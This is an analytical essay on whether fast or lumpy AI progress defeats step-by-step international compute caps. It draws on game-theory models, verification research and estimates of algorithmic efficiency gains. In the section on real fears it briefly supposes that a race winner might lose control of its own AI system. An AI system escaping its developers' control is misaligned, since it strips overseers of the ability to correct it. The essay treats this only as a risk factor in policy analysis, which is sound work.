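# Whether AI capability gains are too lumpy and fast for incremental restraint

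## What is incremental restraint, and why might AI defeat it?

Incremental restraint is a way for rivals to limit a dangerous technology without trusting each other very much. They agree on a series of small steps, and each side checks that the other has kept to the last step before taking the next. Whether this can work for artificial intelligence depends on how quickly and evenly AI improves. A party that cheats for a few months gains little if AI improves gradually, but a few months may be enough to win if the gains are sudden or accumulate quickly.

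### Schelling's small steps

The reasoning goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a book on bargaining first published in 1960. An agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves someone with a reason to cheat, and convincing promises can be hard to make. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper wants to let his prisoner go but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both would gain from a believable promise of silence, but the prisoner may have no way to make one.

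The parties can sometimes get around this by dividing the promise into small steps. Suppose two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. Neither wants to pay first, because both can see that whoever pays second could keep the money instead. Schelling suggests dividing the million into small consecutive contributions. If there are, say, a hundred instalments of $10,000, a donor whose partner stops paying loses $10,000 and stops too. Each keeps the other on a "short tether", so neither ever has more than one instalment at risk.

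Dividing the payments also gives a donor more to lose by cheating. A donor who cheats on the third of a hundred payments loses everything the partner would still have given, while one who cheats on a single, final payment loses nothing. Agreements of this kind hold as long as future exchanges are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) tested a short version of the idea experimentally. Their subjects played a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in the same position.) The subjects played twice, and when they could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds, they moved toward starting small. The method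 relies on some people being willing to cooperate if they think the other player probably will. The second stake should also be larger than the first, but not too much larger, which is a limit that matters for AI.

### Two states and a rising cap

Computation is the obvious thing to ration in AI. Developers train a model by using chips to process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute cap is an agreed limit on training compute or on the size of a chip cluster.

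Two states could agree to train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to send inspectors to each other every six months. If both pass, the cap rises by 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it doubles after five successful rounds. If either fails, the cap stays where it is or the agreement lapses. The six months between inspections are the verification period, and the temptation is what a state could gain by cheating during one period before the other catches it. In Schelling's terms, six months of restraint is one instalment.

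States fear what AI models can do, but they may have to limit compute instead because it is easier to observe. Schelling noted that parties often have to base a bargain on something they can observe, even when it isn't what they care about. For example, a politician who buys votes in a secret ballot may have to make payment depend on winning the election, since he cannot see how anybody voted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors might count compute. Inspectors would first visit data centres to locate the chips and install cameras to check that declared chips do not leave. Each data centre would then record what its chips had done and try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Visits could begin at once if inspectors had access, but most of the other methods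 need years of development.

Training compute is a proxy for ability, and the two can diverge as software improves. Better algorithms and data cut the compute that a given ability requires. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency gained. Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency doubles during the first six months. The cap has gone up by 20%, but a model trained at the new cap has 2.4 times the effective compute of one trained at the old cap six months before. Two states can therefore choose the size of a step in FLOP, but not how much ability it will bring. The Red Cross donors could choose how much to risk because a dollar in the last instalment bought exactly what a dollar in the first one did.

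Nobody has put such a scheme into force, and the detailed plans are more elaborate than this one. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a course in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But in November, President Trump still opposed global AI rules, while President Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China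 Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Schelling thought that rivals divided by a large issue might do well to settle minor ones first, for practice. AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the two presidents agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement and the incident channel both look like the kind of bargain Schelling had in mind, though neither limits anyone's training compute.

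### Lumpy is different from fast

People who doubt that small steps can contain AI tend to say that progress is too lumpy or too fast, and often treat the two as one complaint. Progress is lumpy when a step brings a much larger gain than past progress would suggest for a step of that size. Progress is fast when ordinary, predictable gains add up to a large one before the next check. Here are four invented series, in points of ability, for a technology whose cap rises by the same amount at each check.

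| | Start | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Slow and lumpy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Fast and smooth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Fast and lumpy | 10 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

The two slow series end at the same score, but in the lumpy one the whole gain comes in a single step, after two steps with no gain. The fast and smooth series is predictable because the score doubles every period. It still poses a problem if a rival can double its ability with half a year of secret work.

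Fast progress and lumpy progress need different remedies. If progress is fast but smooth, the parties can check more often. A score that doubles in six months grows by about 12% in one month, so monthly inspections would cut the gain per period from 100% to about 12%, if inspectors could work at that pace. More frequent inspections would not shrink a jump, because all five points in the slow and lumpy series would still arrive together, in one month instead of one half-year. Smaller compute steps may fail for the same reason, unless the jump turns out to be a steep slope when measured more finely.

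Real AI progress shows some of both speed and lumpiness. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports the length of software task that its Claude models could complete, measured by how long a person would need. This rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to twelve hours a year after that. A state that checked on its rival once a year would have found an eightfold gain in the second year, even though a steady doubling every four months produces the same gain. Progress is also lumpier in some respects. According to the same essay, ideas that change the whole approach, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart, with incremental work in between.

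Even smooth progress can be too fast for incremental restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still dangerously steep. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AIs to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. If the parties checked yearly, they would get only about three checks in that time.

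### Secret breach and lawful jump

Incremental restraint can fail in two quite different ways, and better inspection helps with only one of them.

In a secret breach, a state trains above the cap, hides it, and gains too much before the other side finds out. Competition gives states a motive to do this. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic adds that a state or company that carries on in secret while others pause could take the lead, and that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Scher and Thiergart note that a state could hide a run by spreading it over many modest sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, and linking them so that they work as one. Still, this is the failure that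 Schelling's method addresses, since shorter verification periods, smaller steps and better inspectors all reduce how much a cheat can gain before being caught.

A lawful jump is a large capability gain that breaks no rules. A state trains a model exactly at the permitted limit, and it comes out far more capable than anyone expected, perhaps because of a new algorithm or because an ability appears at that scale which smaller models lacked. Inspectors count the chips and correctly report that the state has complied. Schelling's sanction is to withhold the next instalment from a partner who breaks the agreement. Here there has been no breach to punish, and if the gain is big enough, the state may not need a next instalment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, considers a version of this problem and suggests that companies may need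 explicit plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected".

However, a jump in capability that stays within the agreement's limits need not favour one side. If the new ability comes only from reaching a certain amount of compute, two states under the same cap should both get it, provided they use their full allowance and have similar software. That could be very dangerous for other reasons, but neither state would gain a lead. A private software discovery is worse for the agreement, because a rule that limits only FLOP does not require the state that made the discovery to share it.

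The two failures can also make each other worse. A state that sees its rival's models suddenly improve cannot easily tell whether the cause was a lucky discovery or a hidden data centre. Schelling warned that an observable outcome may have several causes, only one of which the agreement covers. So a jump that broke no rules could look like cheating and end the agreement. A state that expects a jump in capability just above the cap also has an unusually good reason to exceed the cap.

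### The parts of the sceptical case

The claim that AI defeats incremental restraint is really several claims, and a reader can accept some without the rest.

One way AI might defeat incremental restraint is that better software erodes the limit. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and even a complete halt to training would not stop all of it. AI Futures Project notes that if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, people would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. If the erosion happened at a known, steady rate, it would be more a nuisance than a defeat, since the parties could lower the limit to match.

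That answer depends on a steady rate of progress. The second claim is that progress is uneven, because discoveries arrive in lumps and abilities appear abruptly as models grow. A schedule agreed in advance cannot allow for gains that nobody foresaw.

The third claim is that AI speeds up AI research, so more and more progress happens within a fixed verification period. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Output per person is also a poor measure of overall progress, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. But if research as a whole ran four times faster, six months between checks would contain two years of work at the old pace.

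The last claim is that a lead becomes decisive, meaning large enough that rivals can no longer resist or recover. The sceptic needs this claim and at least one of the others. Without it, a state that loses out in one period is like the donor who is $10,000 poorer. It has made a bad bargain, so it stops cooperating and catches up. But if a lead can be decisive, one bad step is enough to leave a state unable to recover. The prospect of future exchanges, which was supposed to stop both sides from cheating, also matters little to a state that expects to win before the next one.

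## How large a jump can small steps absorb before cheating pays?

Game theorists study bargains made of small steps as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. A very simple one shows how tempting cheating can become before an agreement breaks down, and why making the steps smaller sometimes helps very little.

### Temptation against the future

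Suppose two states have agreed on a compute cap and inspect each other at the end of every verification period. Four quantities matter to a state that is thinking of cheating:

- v is how much better off the state is, per period, while the agreement holds than it would be after a breakdown.
- g is the temptation, the extra gain from each period of cheating.
- L is the number of periods before the other side finds out and responds.
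- δ (delta) is the discount factor, or how much a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one period later and 0.81 if it comes two periods later.

A state may have a low δ because its leaders are impatient or because they doubt the agreement will last. Political scientists call the influence of later rewards on present choices "the shadow of the future."

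A state that always complies gets v in every period. Discounted, this adds up to v + δv + δ²v and so on, which comes to v/(1−δ). A state that cheats gets v + g for L periods and nothing afterwards, because both sides go back to racing. Its total is (v + g)(1−δ^L)/(1−δ). Comparing the two totals, compliance pays when

δ^L · v ≥ (1−δ^L) · g

The left side reflects the cooperation that a cheat loses after discovery, and the right side what it gains before then.

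The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Let δ be 0.9 and v be 1. If the other side responds after one period, a state complies as long as g is no more than 9, or nine times what cooperation is worth to it per period. If the response takes two periods, the limit falls to about 4.3, and if it takes four, to about 1.9. Quick detection therefore lets cooperation survive much larger ordinary temptations, including those from fast but smooth progress.

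L has to include the time it takes to respond to a breach after finding it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to confront cheats because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors find a breach after one period but their government takes three more to respond, L is four, and most of the benefit of prompt inspection is lost.

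### A chance of winning outright

So far a cheat gains a little each period and then loses the agreement. The more worrying possibility is that it wins before anyone can respond. Let p be the chance that one undetected period of cheating brings a decisive lead, W the value of that lead, and D the value of the game after an ordinary breakdown. If the other side responds after one period, compliance pays when

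g + δp(W−D) ≤ δv/(1−δ)

A party that cheats gains g now and, starting next period, has a probability p of getting W instead of D. It loses all future cooperation, which the right side represents.

With δ still at 0.9 and v still at 1, the right side is 9. If the prize, W−D, is 100 and g is 2, cheating is worth 2 + 90p, and the agreement breaks once p passes about 7.8%. Making the steps so small that g, the ordinary temptation to cheat, disappears would raise that threshold by only about two percentage points, to 10%.

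Whether smaller steps help depends mostly on how much they reduce p. If a planned step would give a cheat a 20% chance of a decisive lead, cheating is worth 2 + 18 = 20, far more than 9. If negotiators cut the step to a quarter of its size and both g and p fall in proportion, cheating is worth only 5 and the state complies. But p might stay at 20%, perhaps because an important ability appears just above the cap or because a new algorithm works at any scale. Cheating is then worth at least 18, however small the step.

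The 10% ceiling is the value of all future cooperation (10) divided by the value of the prize (100). Greater patience helps little here, because a lasting lead brings benefits in every later period, just as cooperation does. At a δ of 0.9, a prize of 100 is equivalent to 10 per period. If δ rises to 0.99, the value of future cooperation rises from 10 to 100, but the value of the prize also rises from 100 to 1,000. With g still at 2, the agreement now breaks when p passes 9.8% instead of 7.8%. The same change in patience raises the limit on ordinary temptation from 9 to 99, so patience protects an agreement much better against a state that wants a quick gain than against one that hopes for a permanent lead.

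### When jumps break no rules

The formula above leaves out lawful jumps because it assumes that a complying state has no chance of a decisive lead. Let q be the chance per period that a complying state gets one, not counting jumps that both states share. Suppose its rival has the same chance, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. The other numbers stay the same.

| Chance of a lawful decisive lead, per state per period (q) | Value of the agreement to each state | Extra chance of winning that makes cheating pay |
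|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7.8 points |
| 2% | 7.4 | 4.8 points |
| 5% | 5.3 | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.6 points |

Lawful jumps make cheating less attractive in one way, since a state that might win anyway gains only the extra chance that cheating adds. But they also make the agreement less valuable, because a lawful jump by either side could end it in any period. This lower value makes the agreement fragile. When q is 5%, a secret project that improves a state's chances by only three percentage points is worth the risk.

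### What economists have added to Schelling

Economists have written a lot about Schelling's small steps, and some of their results are discouraging. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) analyses two partners who take turns paying toward a project and cannot get their money back. They may never finish a project that would benefit both, because each has to pay before the rest of the money is certain. They do better if each pays only once their pledges cover the whole cost, but rival states usually have nobody they trust to hold the pledges.

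Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, are more hopeful. They find that contributors can essentially complete a project if they have many periods to give, want similar things, and are either patient or able to act at short intervals. In some solutions, the time to completion shrinks toward zero as the periods get shorter. This supports frequent inspection, but contributors in the model can see the running total after every period, which is more realistic for money than for AI capability.

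Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested these ideas in an experiment. According to the theory, giving in several rounds should help only if finishing the project brings an extra lump of benefit. Their subjects did give more over several rounds, which is mildly encouraging, but not for the reason the theory gives.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) comes closest to arms control of the papers in this literature. It studies cooperation that neither side can take back, and mentions disarmament as an example because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. If cooperation is irreversible, a state can punish cheating only by refusing to cooperate further. The parties can therefore never move to full cooperation at once, because neither would have any further cooperation left to withhold.

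Suppose each unit of disarmament lowers a state's own payoff by 0.6 and raises its rival's by 1. In Lockwood and Thomas's simplest case, no disarmament happens unless δ is above 0.6. If δ is 0.9, the best schedule completes a third of the disarmament in the first period, and each later step is two-thirds the size of the one before. Disarmament reaches 33%, then 56%, then 70%, and approaches 100% but never reaches it. If the loss to the disarming state rises smoothly with each unit, cooperation can stop well short of the ideal, because near the end the remaining mutual gains are tiny but the loss a state avoids by holding back is not.

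They also consider a benefit that jumps at the end, so that a rival's complete disarmament is worth much more than its almost complete disarmament. The parties never reach the jump, however patient they are, because each would hold back at the last step, when the other has no further concession to withhold in response. In their example, the parties end up with an average payoff close to 0.5 when 1.5 was available.

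AI restraint should be easier than this because it can be reversed. A state that has stopped training large models can start again, so it can punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation it has already given. Lockwood and Thomas find that this kind of reversibility helps, and that it lets sufficiently patient players cooperate fully from the start. But the gains from cheating on an AI agreement are hard to reverse. A state can copy a trained model and hide the copies, and its engineers will remember a new algorithm after inspectors have shut the project down.

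States may also go slowly because they are unsure of each other. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who do not know each other's intentions and jointly choose how much to put at stake. They start with low stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. This is nearly the opposite of Lockwood and Thomas's schedule for irreversible steps, which begins with large steps and shrinks them. An AI agreement would have to deal with both mistrust and irreversibility. Watson's partners also know how much they are risking in each period, whereas two states could raise a cap by 5% as a small test of good faith and learn later that they had risked more than they thought.

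### When power shifts too fast to bargain

An expected jump can wreck an agreement even if nobody cheats. Political scientist Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why, using a model of bargaining between states whose relative power is changing.

A rising state and a declining state share a stream of benefits. Either can go to war, which destroys some of the benefits and gives the rest to the winner. Because of that loss, there is always a division that both would prefer to fighting. But the declining state knows that its rival will soon be able to demand more. The rising state would like to promise moderation, but the promise isn't believable because it will have every reason to break it once it is strong. If the declining state expects to lose too much, it fights while it still has the advantage.

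Powell's condition for this is that the shift in power during one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. In symbols, bargaining fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can each guarantee themselves, by force if necessary, and B is everything there is to divide. For very patient states in the simplest case, this reduces to Δ(1−d) > d, where d is the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy and Δ (capital delta) is the rise in one side's chance of winning. If war would destroy 10% of what is at stake, a rise of more than about 11 percentage points leads to war. If it would destroy 20%, the rise has to exceed 25 points. And if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough, since a chance of winning cannot go up by more than 100 points.

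The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the benefits are worth 1 per period (10 in all, with δ at 0.9), war would destroy 20% of the benefits, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%. The declining state can expect 5.6 from fighting now. If it waits, the most it can get is all the benefits until its rival has risen and 0.44 per period after that. That is worth about 5.0 if the rise takes one period, 5.5 if it takes two and 5.9 if it takes three, so the declining state fights in the first two cases and makes a deal in the third. Spreading out a shift in power can therefore prevent war, which is a point in favour of slowing AI down even if nothing can reduce the total change.

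Patience lowers the threshold for war in this model, because a patient state cares more about the long period in which it will be weak. With δ at 0.9 and the same starting odds and cost of war, the declining state fights only if the sudden rise exceeds about 31 points. As δ approaches 1, that threshold falls to 25.

Powell also considers bargains in which each concession itself changes the balance of power, as when states negotiate over strategic territory. If power shifts smoothly with each slice of land, the states can keep making small concessions and never fight. But if one slice contains a mountain pass, a small concession can produce a sudden military advantage. Powell finds that this jump must be at least d/(1−d) to ensure fighting, the same threshold as before. Raising a cap past the point where an important ability appears could be like conceding a mountain pass, except that nobody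 knows in advance where that point is.

Uncertainty softens the result because the relevant quantity in Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) is the expected shift, so a 10% chance of a 50-point rise counts as a five-point rise. However, the same article describes how a temporary advantage can cause conflict. In one of the civil war models it reviews, rebels fight when the government is briefly weak because they know that any concessions they win will disappear once the government recovers. A state with a temporary lead in AI might reason the same way about a rival that is about to catch up.

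Powell assumes that both sides know how power will change. That fits AI poorly, since even developers are often unsure what their next model will be able to do. A jump that nobody foresees cannot provoke a preventive attack. It is also unclear how much a fight would destroy. Between nuclear powers, a full war might destroy so much that no shift in AI capability would justify it. But a worried state could instead sabotage its rival's data centres, or leave the agreement and race. If such a response would destroy only 5% of what is at stake, and would work as well as war, a shift in power of little more than five percentage points would be enough to justify it. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this type do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused it, and it is even less obvious how racing would.

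A more direct reply to Powell is that states can bargain over power itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not simply limit its future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes. If states can negotiate such limits, shifts in power need not lead to war. Incremental restraint on AI attempts this kind of bargain. It should work for growth that both sides can foresee and measure, such as a planned increase in the number of chips, but a state can't agree to give up an advantage it doesn't foresee.

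### Inspections that help the inspector

Whether states comply also depends on how likely inspectors are to detect cheating, and states may refuse the inspections that would make detection likely enough. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this reluctance to be inspected is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but it may also reveal where the state's forces are and how to attack them. If no level of monitoring is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, no agreement is possible.

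In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms and the other can monitor it. A deal survives if the expected loss from getting caught outweighs the expected gain from success, much as in the formula with p and W. Suppose the chance of success is 5%, g is 2 and the other numbers are as before. The state complies if the other state is sure to notice a breach, but cheats once the chance of detection falls below about 71%. If satellites and spies would notice half of all breaches and inspectors on the ground would notice 90%, the agreement needs inspectors, and it fails if the state being inspected decides that letting them in is too dangerous.

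Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. The great powers did limit the construction of capital ships, the largest warships, which they could count by espionage alone. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

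The largest data centres, like capital ships, may be difficult to hide. What happens inside them is harder to check, because inspectors who examine how a state uses its chips might also learn its algorithms, find a way to steal its models or work out how to disable the site.

Several of the model's assumptions look optimistic for AI. It assumes periods short enough that a state can arm only modestly in each one, which gives the other side time to react. A sudden jump in capability would violate this. The model also assumes that everyone immediately learns of a successful cheater's new strength, whereas a state could keep a powerful AI system secret. Monitoring in the model never produces a false alarm, but a lawful breakthrough could easily look like a breach. The main version's assumption that only one side arms matters less, because Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So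 Rare* shows that the main results still hold when both can.

### Which way real fears push

None of these models gives actual values for p, W and δ, and reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten. The considerations that would change those estimates are easier to identify.

The risk of disaster helps restraint by making victory less attractive. Suppose the winner of an AI race would have a one in four chance of losing control of its own system, and that this would be as bad as winning is good. The expected value of winning then falls from 100 to 50, and the agreement can tolerate a p of about 15.6%, twice as much as before. The risk of disaster also makes breakdown worse, because both states may then take risks that neither would take under an agreement. If breakdown is worth 10 less to each state than in the original example, the agreement can tolerate a p of about 16%, even if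 winning is still worth 100.

It's less clear that governments respond to danger this way. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the false alarms and near-disasters of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July 2026 employee statement, warned that governments might tolerate catastrophic risks because they were afraid of falling behind.

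Uncertainty about who would win lowers p. For cheating to succeed, a secret project must produce a large gain, the gain must be decisive, and the rival must not have an undisclosed advance of its own. If a state gives the project a 20% chance of a large gain and each of the other two conditions a 50% chance, p is only 5%, which is low enough for compliance in the original example. But states act on their beliefs, so a government that overrates its scientists may cheat when the true odds are poor. A state must also believe that its rival's p is low, or it will expect the rival to cheat.

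Civilian uses have the opposite effect because they lower v. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, so states want to limit the competition without losing the civilian benefits. A compute cap that delayed useful medicines would make the agreement worth less to all its members. Staying on guard for decades is also expensive. Powell quotes President Eisenhower worrying in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

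Mistrust makes an agreement much harder to sustain because states give less weight to the future. If each state thinks there is a 10% chance in every period that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason, such as a change of government, the value of future cooperation falls from 9 to about 4.3. With g at 2, the highest tolerable p drops from 7.8% to 2.5%. However, New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of a new book by Jane Vaynman, reports that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can sometimes make arms control possible.

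States that expect to deal with each other for a long time would find it easier to keep an agreement but could find it harder to reach one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, notes that the exact terms of a deal matter more if it will last a long time, so each side has a reason to hold out for a better offer. This delay is a particular problem for AI because both states may keep improving their models while they argue about where to set the first cap.

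## How fast does better software wear away a fixed limit on compute?

Software progress (better algorithms and data) weakens a compute cap even if both states obey it. Most estimates put this progress at between 2× and 60× a year. The effective compute allowed by the cap would double in a year at the low rate and in about two months at the high rate.

### How researchers measure software progress

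Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they infer it from released models. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its ability, usually its scores on benchmarks (standard tests).

The simpler of the two main methods is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it, and fit a line through those that used less training compute than any before them. If the first used 10^25 FLOP and a model released a year later used 10^24, progress at that level was 10× a year. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The rate varied with the level of ability. The median was 16× a year, and the average, using weights Scher chose for each level, was about 60×.

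These lines often rest on a handful of models, so a single outlier can skew them badly. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that one level in Scher's data implies progress of 30,000× a year. He also mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year. The likelier explanation is that one company used more compute than it needed to.

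Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, found that estimates of this type can also differ about tenfold depending on whether the researcher picks an easy or a difficult performance level. Newer language models often reason at length before they answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead spent when the model is used.

The other method is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, time and ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

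C = k · log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of its software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that one company had trained with the same algorithms and data. This gave a k of 0.168. For every other model they subtracted the ability that its compute would explain, which left b. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better software was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

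The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two of the families imply software progress of 4× and 5× a year, but the third implies 20×. In that family, extra compute seems to add less ability, so the method attributes more of the overall improvement to software. The equation also assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, which may be wrong.

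Ho and colleagues got different estimates from other approaches. Lines through the models that used the least compute gave a median of 10× a year, with results ranging from 2× to 400×. A regression of ability on compute and release date gave 20×, but that figure is hard to trust because companies were increasing their compute and improving their software over the same years, so the regression cannot easily separate the two. Estimating k from all the models at once gave only about 3×, though they expect this approach to produce an underestimate.

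### What the estimates say

For several years, the standard estimate was that better software cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3 a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that paper found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months) across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2× to 6× a year, also from a 2024 study.

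That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies have since put much more effort into post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include some of the gains from post-training. They measure ability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and estimate software progress at about 3.5× a year. Their 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×, and they had only two model families from which to estimate the effect of extra compute.

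In the February 2026 essay, Anson Ho estimated software progress at around 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho adds that the answer might change from day to day. Part of the case for fast progress is that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, does much better than GPT-3 on a common test of knowledge, although the two took about the same amount of compute to train. That works out to progress of between 2× and 5× a year.

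Some of the newest estimates are much lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Every record is fully documented, so the compute figures are unusually good. With data and model size held constant, Gundlach estimates that efficiency improved by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026. Including gains from better data raises the estimate to about 2.2×. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and the competition leaves out post-training.

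Steven Byrnes is sceptical for a different reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Most of the rest would then be better data, learning from larger models, and engineering improvements that eventually reach a ceiling. Byrnes says he is no expert on this, but Anson Ho has a similar worry. Efficiency gains of 10× a year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects better data accounts for much of the difference.

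Whether the gains come from algorithms or data matters less for a compute cap, though, because a cap on FLOP restricts neither. The low estimates mostly leave out things that a state under a cap could still improve, so they are probably too low for judging how long a cap would last. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some innovations help more at larger scales. If so, part of the measured progress might disappear once compute stopped growing, and a cap would erode more slowly.

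A cap may also hold better for some abilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the best attainable score kept rising. Some of the stability could be due to a benchmark running out of hard questions, but the result is hard to reconcile with very fast progress on every kind of task.

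### Small evaders and runaway leaders

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating catch-up progress with frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that somebody has already achieved. Frontier progress is the gain in efficiency that lets the best models become more capable. Catch-up should usually be faster, because followers know the ability is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train their own models on the leader's output. Scher's 16× to 60× is explicitly a catch-up rate. The 6× from Ho and colleagues is closer to frontier progress, because it tracks the most capable models and excludes those known to have learned from a larger one.

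Catch-up progress matters most for small evaders. Suppose a company first reaches a dangerous ability with 10^26 FLOP, and a group with 100 hidden chips wants to copy it. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about a fifth of the peak speed that Gundlach gives for Nvidia's H100, the group can do roughly 1.3 × 10^24 operations in a year. The compute required must therefore fall about 80-fold before a year-long run is enough. That takes four years if the requirement falls 3× a year, 1.6 years at 16× and just over one year at 60×. The faster rates may overstate how quickly such a group could catch up, because they describe what the most efficient developers achieved, and a small group might not have the staff or data to match them.

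One state pulling ahead of another is a different problem. If two states train at the same cap, but one's software improves by 10× a year and the other's by 5×, the first will have 1.4 times the effective compute of the second after six months and twice as much after a year. Fast catch-up is reassuring here, because the same 60× that makes it hopeless to keep an ability from small groups for many years would also let the trailing state easily copy its rival's latest ability. The lead would then be short-lived, unless the leader could use it decisively in the meantime.

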